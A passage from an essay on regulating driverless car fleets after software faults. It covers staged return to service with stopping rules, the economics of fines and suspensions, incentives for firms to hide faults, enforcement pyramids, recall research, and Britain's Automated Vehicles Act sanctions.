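| 200 driverless cars, 5 weeks | 500 | first entry | 5% | 37% |
| All 4,000 cars, 4 weeks | 8,000 | fourth entry | 1% | under 0.1% |

In the first stage, engineers send each car to about one closure a day. A takeover counts as a failure unless the recording shows that the car was already avoiding the lane. The first failure does not end the test, because that rule would reject a good repair 26% of the time, but the engineers should investigate the failure before continuing.

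The second stage mainly tests for problems that appear when nobody is at the wheel. It gives weak evidence about how the cars handle closures, because they meet closures only as often as in ordinary driving. The 200 cars drive a million miles between them, so the regulator can also stop the trial at the third injury crash. A fleet with Waymo's average crash rate would have three injury crashes about 3% of the time, and one that had become as dangerous as human drivers would have them 73% of the time.

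In the third stage, the fourth entry sends the fleet back to 200 cars. At the old failure rate, the fleet would reach that fourth entry in about half a week. Monitoring should continue after the four weeks, because a later update can undo the repair. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how the company checks its cars after release against the measures it used to approve them. A regulator could ask for those results.

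The regulator has to set the stopping rules beforehand. If a developer could repeat the first stage until it passed, a half repair would have a 16% chance of passing within ten attempts. A failed stage should therefore lead to a new repair, and the failure should stay on the record. An update during a stage should restart the count unless the developer can show that the update doesn't affect the fault.

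If Waymo had returned its cars to the freeways in stages after its June 2026 repair, the first group might not have revealed that the cars could still enter closed lanes, but fewer road crews would have been at risk.

Keeping a fleet off the road can also lead to more injuries. If the whole fleet were as safe as Waymo's, all but the test cars stayed off the road during the first two stages, and human drivers drove 80% of the fleet's usual miles instead, there would be about 80 extra injury crashes in nine weeks. If the fault is confined to freeways, the regulator can run the stages there and leave the other cars in service on city streets. If it isn't, 400 supervised cars could finish the first stage in a week, provided the company can find enough trained drivers.

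### Open-ended bans and fixed terms

Critics can object that California's open-ended rules let an official prolong a ban indefinitely without saying what is missing. Covington points out that the rules don't define "unreasonable risk", one of the grounds for revoking a permit. After an immediate suspension, the company must also show at the hearing why the suspension should not continue.

The DMV has deadlines for reviewing a new application but none for reviewing a suspended company's evidence of a repair. It has 30 business days to tell an applicant whether its application is incomplete, and another 30 after the application is complete to list any deficiencies. Regulators can leave questions open for a long time even without a ban, as NHTSA has with its query into Tesla's Autopilot repair.

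A fixed-term ban would give the company certainty, but it suits people better than software. A driver may return from a six-month ban more careful, but waiting alone doesn't change a parked car's code. A developer facing a 90-day ban could simply wait it out. One that finished a good repair on day 10 would still have to wait 80 days, while its passengers used more dangerous cars.

The objection and the reply are each partly right. The regulator should have to answer by a deadline and give its reasons, but the ban should not end automatically on a set date. The DMV could publish the tests and stopping rules when it issues the order, and then have 30 days to approve each stage or explain in writing what is missing. It could add a test if a new fault were found, but it would have to explain why.

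If the DMV missed its deadline, the company could start the 200-car stage but could not go beyond it. Even if the repair had failed completely, those cars would enter about two closed lanes in five weeks, compared with 40 for the whole fleet. A company that had misled the DMV should not get this automatic permission, because the case for it depends on data the company supplies.

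## Whether sanctions lead developers to build safer systems

Returning a system to service in stages tests the repair of one fault. What that fault cost the developer partly determines whether it takes more care over its next release. Economists have a standard model of how large that cost should be, but there is much less evidence on how companies respond to it.

### When care costs less than the penalty

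Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) treated breaking the law as a choice in which people compare their gain with the punishment they can expect. Steven Shavell and other economists later applied the same reasoning to firms that cause accidents.

Suppose a precaution costs a developer c a year and prevents n harmful events, each of which does h of harm. The authorities trace a share p of such events to the developer and charge it a penalty F each time. A developer that cares only about money will take the precaution if it costs less than the penalties it avoids:

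c < n × p × F

The public gains from the precaution whenever c is less than n × h. The two conditions agree if

F = h / p

so the penalty should be the harm divided by the chance of detection.

Suppose extra testing costs a developer $3 million a year and prevents four crashes a year that would each do $1 million of harm. If the regulator traces half of such crashes to the software and charges the developer $1 million for each one it traces, testing saves the developer only $2 million in penalties, so the developer skips it. If the penalty is $2 million per traced crash, testing saves $4 million and the developer pays for it. If courts already make the developer pay victims $1 million for each traced crash, the regulator needs to charge only $1 million more.

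The model works best for precautions whose value the developer can judge in advance. Waymo's engineers could not have learned from any penalty that a new prediction method would make their cars break the rule about school buses. But a developer that pays for every harmful fault, foreseeable or not, has a reason to release risky updates less often.

### What a suspension costs as a punishment

Punishment itself causes a loss to society, which Amherst College's teaching note *The Basic Mathematics of Gary Becker’s Crime and Punishment* adds to the damage from offences and the expense of catching offenders. Fines cause almost no such loss, because someone else receives the money the offender loses. *Optimal use of fines and imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1984) assumes for simplicity that they cause none. A suspension is more like prison, because passengers lose the service and some of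 them switch to more dangerous cars.

The developer's own loss from a suspension is roughly

daily margin per car × number of cars × days

where the margin is what a car earns in a day minus the costs the company saves by parking it.

The hypothetical fleet that has trouble with roadworks has about 10,000 cars. If each car earns a margin of $100 a day, a suspension costs the developer $1 million a day. Over 30 days that is $30 million, or 15 times the $2 million assumed above to be the right penalty for the crash. A start-up with 50 cars would lose only $150,000 in that time, less than a tenth of the right penalty. The large company would lose $2 million after two days of suspension, while the start-up would take 400 days to lose that much.

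A suspension lasts until the developer has found a repair and the regulator has checked it. A careless developer with a simple bug can therefore lose less than a careful one with an obscure bug.

The margin can even be negative, so a start-up that loses money on every trip saves cash while its cars are parked, although it also loses time and perhaps investors. Losing investors can matter far more than losing fares, as it probably did for Cruise, but no regulator can set how large that loss is.

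In the same example, a full shutdown adds 24 injury crashes a week as passengers turn to human drivers, and it costs the developer $7 million a week. A $7 million fine would hurt the developer just as much without causing those crashes. A suspension is therefore a wasteful way to punish, and only the harm it prevents while the cars are parked can justify it.

### Hiding faults

If reporting a fault always leads to a sanction, a company can avoid the sanction by staying silent. Suppose the developer of the 10,000 cars finds a fault and expects that reporting it will lead to a 30-day suspension, which would cost $30 million. If the developer hides the fault, there is a one-in-five chance that the regulator will find out and suspend the fleet anyway, so staying silent costs $6 million on average. The regulator would have to add a penalty of more than $120 million for hiding the fault to make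 reporting cheaper.

Cruise's failure to mention the dragging fits this pattern, although its lawyers blamed poor judgment rather than calculation. In a review of research on recalls, Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) point out that outside pressure could lead managers to start more voluntary recalls, or to suppress them to avoid looking incompetent and damaging their careers. They consider both responses plausible and leave the question of which is more common to future research.

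A developer can also choose not to look for faults. A company that never searches its driving data for near misses has none to report or conceal. This is harder to punish than lying, and any fault the search would have revealed remains in every car.

### Threats that nobody believes

The threat of suspension deters a developer only if the developer expects the regulator to carry it out. The more people rely on a fleet, the more harm a suspension does, and the less likely the regulator is to order one. If the developer of the 10,000 cars sees one chance in 20 of a 30-day suspension, its expected cost is $1.5 million. A $2 million fine that was sure to be imposed would deter the developer more.

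The developer can also make itself harder to stop by expanding quickly, driving out competitors with low fares, or signing contracts to carry hospital patients. The same problem arises with an AI model that hospitals cannot replace. A sanction that goes unused for a long time also becomes less of a threat, as with the FDA's power to order recalls.

Smaller threats are easier to believe. For example, a regulator can forbid a company to add cars to its fleet without taking service away from current passengers, but the order may still hurt the company badly if it has promised its investors growth.

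### The enforcement pyramid

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a well-known answer to both problems in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Their regulator begins with persuasion. If the company resists, the regulator moves on to warnings, fines and criminal charges, and finally to suspending and then revoking the licence. If the company starts to cooperate, the regulator returns to milder measures. They drew this as a pyramid because most cases should end at the wide base, where the regulator only has to talk. They thought persuasion would work best when the company knew severe sanctions were available.

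If sanctions were scaled to the fault, a company that reports a small fault would expect a small response, so it would have less reason to hide it. The regulator would also have several sanctions it could use without cutting the public off from a system it relies on.

Critics, including Robert Baldwin and Julia Black in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008), object that some dangers are too serious for a gradual approach. This objection applies strongly to identical copies. If 10,000 cars share a fault that could kill people, a regulator may not have time to start with a warning letter.

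According to the Department for Transport's *Research on automated vehicles and sanctions systems* (2025), inspectors at Britain's rail regulator normally compare the actual risk with a tolerable level, then consider how clear the standard was and how the company has behaved. If they find a risk of serious personal injury, they skip the early steps and issue a notice prohibiting the activity.

Another weakness of the pyramid is that it rewards cooperation, which doesn't always produce safe software. Waymo reported the closed-lane fault and restricted its own cars, but they later entered closed lanes again. A regulator that became stricter only when a company resisted would have had no reason to act. Regulators should also become stricter when a repair fails, even if the company is cooperating.

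The pyramid doesn't fully solve the credibility problem either, because a developer that is confident the regulator will never use the top step can wait out the lower ones. The regulator should therefore look for a severe final sanction that the public could tolerate, such as a long freeze on growth or the loss of access to one profitable type of road.

### How companies behaved after recalls

Most of the evidence on whether companies improve after a public sanction comes from carmakers. Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman (1985) examined whether recalls cost companies enough to matter by comparing the share prices of American drug and car makers around recall announcements with what the wider market's movements would predict. They found that shareholders lost far more than the companies spent on the recalls. But when George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly (1988) re-examined the car recalls,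 they found little evidence of such losses.

Haunschild and Rhee (2004), in *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*, found that carmakers learned more from recalls they chose than from recalls the government forced on them. They tested how past recalls of each kind affected later recall rates among companies that sold passenger cars in the United States between 1966 and 1999. Companies had fewer forced recalls after voluntary recalls than after forced ones. Haunschild and Rhee suggest that companies investigate less deeply when somebody else makes the decision.

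This result supports giving companies room to act first. However, a company that readily recalls its own cars leaves the government fewer faults to act on, so it would have fewer forced recalls even if its cars were no safer. Officially voluntary recalls can also be made under pressure from a federal investigation, as Tesla's Autopilot recall was.

Recall counts also depend on what managers decide to announce. *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls* (Astvansh, Wang and Wei, 2022) found that news coverage affected voluntary recalls for severe faults but not forced recalls. A fall in recalls after a sanction could therefore mean that products have improved, reporters have lost interest, or managers have become less willing to admit faults.

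Kalaignanam and colleagues (2013) studied car brands sold in the United States and found that larger recalls were followed by better reliability, fewer injuries and fewer recalls. Reliability improved more at companies whose models shared more components. If that holds for software, developers whose AI systems run as identical copies should learn a lot from a recall. But part of the improvement may be a return to normal, because companies tend to have their largest recalls after unusually bad years.

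Bae and Benítez-Silva (2011) combined accident records with recall data and estimated that recalls modestly reduced accidents in the recalled models. The reduction was larger for hazardous defects, and models had fewer accidents when owners had more of the faulty cars repaired. This is good evidence that repairing faulty cars prevents accidents, and a software developer can fix almost every copy of a system within days. It doesn't show that recalls led manufacturers to design their next models better.

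None of these results applies directly to AI developers. A carmaker pays for parts and labour on every recalled car, but a software update costs about the same for ten cars or ten thousand. Recalls therefore probably deter software developers less, unless customers or investors react strongly. The studies of AI-enabled medical devices examined which devices manufacturers recall, but not whether the manufacturers' later products improved, so they don't show whether recalls lead to safer systems.

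It would also be hard to measure the effect on a single developer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth fall in incidents at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 350 incidents before the sanction and an equal distance driven afterwards. Waymo drives 4 million miles a week and has about 2.7 injury crashes in that time, so collecting the first 350 would take about two and a half years. Its two dozen entries into closed lanes in 2026 are far too few to detect such a fall.

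### Britain's range of sanctions

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives the British government sanctions at almost every level of severity. It requires each authorised vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity", the company responsible for keeping its driving safe and legal. Companies that run vehicles with nobody on board in charge may also need an operator's licence.

| Sanction | What the government can do |
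|---|---|
| Compliance notice | Require specified action by a deadline |
| Redress notice | Make the company put right or compensate for road users' loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance |
| Monetary penalty | Charge a sum, and add to it daily if a breach of the rules continues |
| Variation | Change the conditions of the authorisation, for example by limiting where the vehicle drives |
| Suspension or withdrawal | Stop authorised use temporarily or permanently |

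A redress notice would suit a mass stall of robotaxis, which may injure nobody but hold up thousands of people.

The government can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation without the company's agreement if the company has broken a requirement or the vehicle has committed a traffic infraction. It can also do so if the vehicle no longer passes the Act's test of safe and legal driving in all the conditions its authorisation covers. It can suspend an authorisation on suspicion alone while it investigates. Normally it must first give its reasons and consider the company's reply, but in an urgent case the Act's first schedule lets it suspend at once and hear the company afterwards. The company can appeal to a tribunal.

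A single traffic infraction allows the government to use any of these options. A fleet of thousands will commit infractions regularly, so the government will nearly always have the power to suspend it, and companies will need to know how the government intends to choose. The UK government's *Call for Evidence Developing AV Regulatory Framework*, which opened in December 2025, outlines how the regulator would decide. It would try advice and warnings first, then consider how serious the incident was, what caused it, whether it had happened before, and whether the company had broken the rules in the past.

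The Act is much harsher on concealment. A company commits a crime if it gives the government misleading safety information or fails to provide safety information that the rules require. The person it has named as responsible for the information also commits a crime, unless they took all reasonable precautions, as does any senior manager who consented to or connived in the offence. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or 14 years if someone dies or is seriously injured in the kind of incident that accurate information would have warned of.

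Nobody yet knows how well this works, because the government can't authorise a vehicle until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. The government planned to submit the statement in 2027, according to its *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026).

A separate permit for driverless passenger services became available in May 2026. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reported in September that nobody had used it yet, and that London's first robotaxis were running under ordinary private hire rules with a person on board. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) explains that a driverless service in London also needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority.

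### What Ipsos found for the British government

The Department for Transport commissioned the research company Ipsos to study other regulated industries to find out which of these sanctions would make companies comply. Ipsos held three scoping interviews and reviewed published material. It then consulted 13 people or organisations, 12 by interview and one in writing. Six were regulators, five were businesses or trade groups, and two were academics.

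The people Ipsos consulted favoured graduated sanctions and open reporting. They warned that heavy punishment could stifle innovation and discourage companies from reporting near misses. Many admired aviation's "just culture", in which people can report mistakes without fear of unfair punishment. When Britain's Civil Aviation Authority handles violations this way, most cases end in education or training, but gross negligence and wilful violations can still lead to further action.

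The Ipsos study is of little help on the question that prompted it. Ipsos writes that sanctions of every severity lead to positive outcomes, but that it is hard to draw firm conclusions about which work faster or better. Its review of published material found significant gaps in the evidence on effectiveness, and Ipsos lists how companies react to different types of sanction as a topic for future research.

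More than a third of the 13 participants were businesses and trade groups, which have an interest in mild sanctions. One of them thought it unreasonable to make a manufacturer ground its fleet over a particular incident. That may often be true, but it depends on the incident. The list of participants has no separate category for crash victims, passengers or road safety groups, who might have judged such an incident differently.

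Industry's answers were not all self-serving, however. One business or trade representative said that a regime without real enforcement power was worse than none, and another said that the threat of sanctions gave companies a reason to be transparent. Regulators also supported a gradual approach. The study is useful as a record of what experienced people believe, but it can't show that their preferred system produces safer vehicles.

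### Fines compared with operating limits

A fine can match the harm much more closely than a suspension can, and it lets passengers keep their service. But it doesn't stop the danger. If the developer of the hypothetical fleet pays a fine and keeps its vehicles driving near roadworks, the crashes there will continue until it fixes the fault.

An operating limit gives the developer a continuing reason to repair the system, because its income recovers only once the regulator accepts the repair. A daily penalty can have a similar effect. In Britain, the government could order a company to make a repair by a certain date and then charge it for each day it was late.

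A developer's wealth limits how much a fine can deter it. A developer with $1 million can't pay $2 million, so raising the fine above $1 million won't make it more careful. Regulators and businesses told Ipsos that a large company can absorb a fine that would ruin a small one. Thames Water, a large British utility, has argued that penalties for missing targets it considered unachievable would damage its finances. A fine that takes the money a company needs for repairs may even delay them.

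Legal maximums can also be too low, as California's was for Cruise. The British government asked for views on several fixed limits for its scheme, some of them above £25 million. If a fault does £5 million of harm and has a one-in-ten chance of detection, the right penalty would be £50 million, so even a £25 million limit would be too low.

The UK government is also considering a maximum fine based on turnover, as in Britain's gas industry, where it is 10%. For a start-up with a turnover of £2 million, the maximum would be £200,000, although its cars could do as much damage as any other company's. Data protection law avoids this problem by allowing fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That would suit automated vehicles better, provided the government counts the turnover of the whole corporate group, since a rich company new to Britain may earn almost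 nothing there.

Fines and limits therefore work better together than as alternatives. The regulator can base the limit on the danger, and the fine on the harm and the company's conduct. A careful company with a dangerous fault would then face a strict limit and a small fine. A company that had lied about a minor fault might face a large fine but keep all its cars on the road.

### Leniency for honest reports

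The natural next step is to treat a fault mildly if the company reports it promptly and severely if the company hides it. Britain's Environment Agency already does something like this with pollution. According to Ipsos, the agency's starting point for penalties is £1 million for the most serious deliberate offences by large organisations, within a range of £300,000 to £3 million. Deliberate concealment counts against the company, while cooperation and early admissions can reduce the penalty.

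In Becker's model, however, mild treatment still includes a penalty. If a company reports every fault, the chance of detection is 100%, so the right penalty equals the harm. For the crash that does $1 million of damage, an honest company should pay $1 million, including whatever it pays the victims, instead of $2 million. If it paid nothing, it would have good reason to report its faults but little reason to prevent them.

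Operating limits make it more expensive for a developer to report a fault. Suppose the regulator responds to the report by keeping the 10,000 cars away from roadworks for 30 days, which costs the developer 5% of its margin, or $1.5 million. Reporting then costs $2.5 million in total. If the regulator has a one in five chance of discovering a hidden fault and would then impose the same limit, the penalty for hiding it must exceed $11 million to make hiding more expensive than reporting, which is heavy but plausible. If every report led to a 30-day suspension of the whole fleet, the penalty would have to exceed $125 million.

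The proposal therefore depends on narrow limits and a reasonable chance of discovery. If that chance fell from one in five to one in 50, even the narrow limit would require a penalty of more than $123 million. A regulator can raise the chance by collecting data directly from the cars, comparing it with police reports, and protecting employees who speak up. The Environment Agency, for example, opened a confidential reporting portal for water company workers in March 2024. The law can also threaten managers with prison, since they wouldn't personally pay a corporate fine.

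Honest companies can repeat a mistake, as Waymo did with closed lanes. If leniency had no limit, a company could keep reporting the same fault and never fix it properly. The discount should shrink each time a repair fails, unless the company can show that the new incidents have a different cause.

Leniency also does not address companies that choose not to look for problems. The British Act partly covers this by requiring a company that gives misleading safety information to prove that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. A regulator could go further and require every developer to search its data for certain events, such as entries into closed lanes, and report how many it finds. Failing to search would then be an offence in itself.

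Engineers may still hesitate to speak freely to a body that can fine their employer. Britain plans to have independent inspectors investigate incidents without assigning blame, and the regulator that imposes sanctions won't be able to demand the inspectors' evidence. This should encourage candour, but both bodies may have to investigate the same crash. It could also be dangerous if the inspectors found a fault in every car and the regulator didn't know. The inspectors would need a way to warn the regulator the same day without handing over what the engineers had told them.
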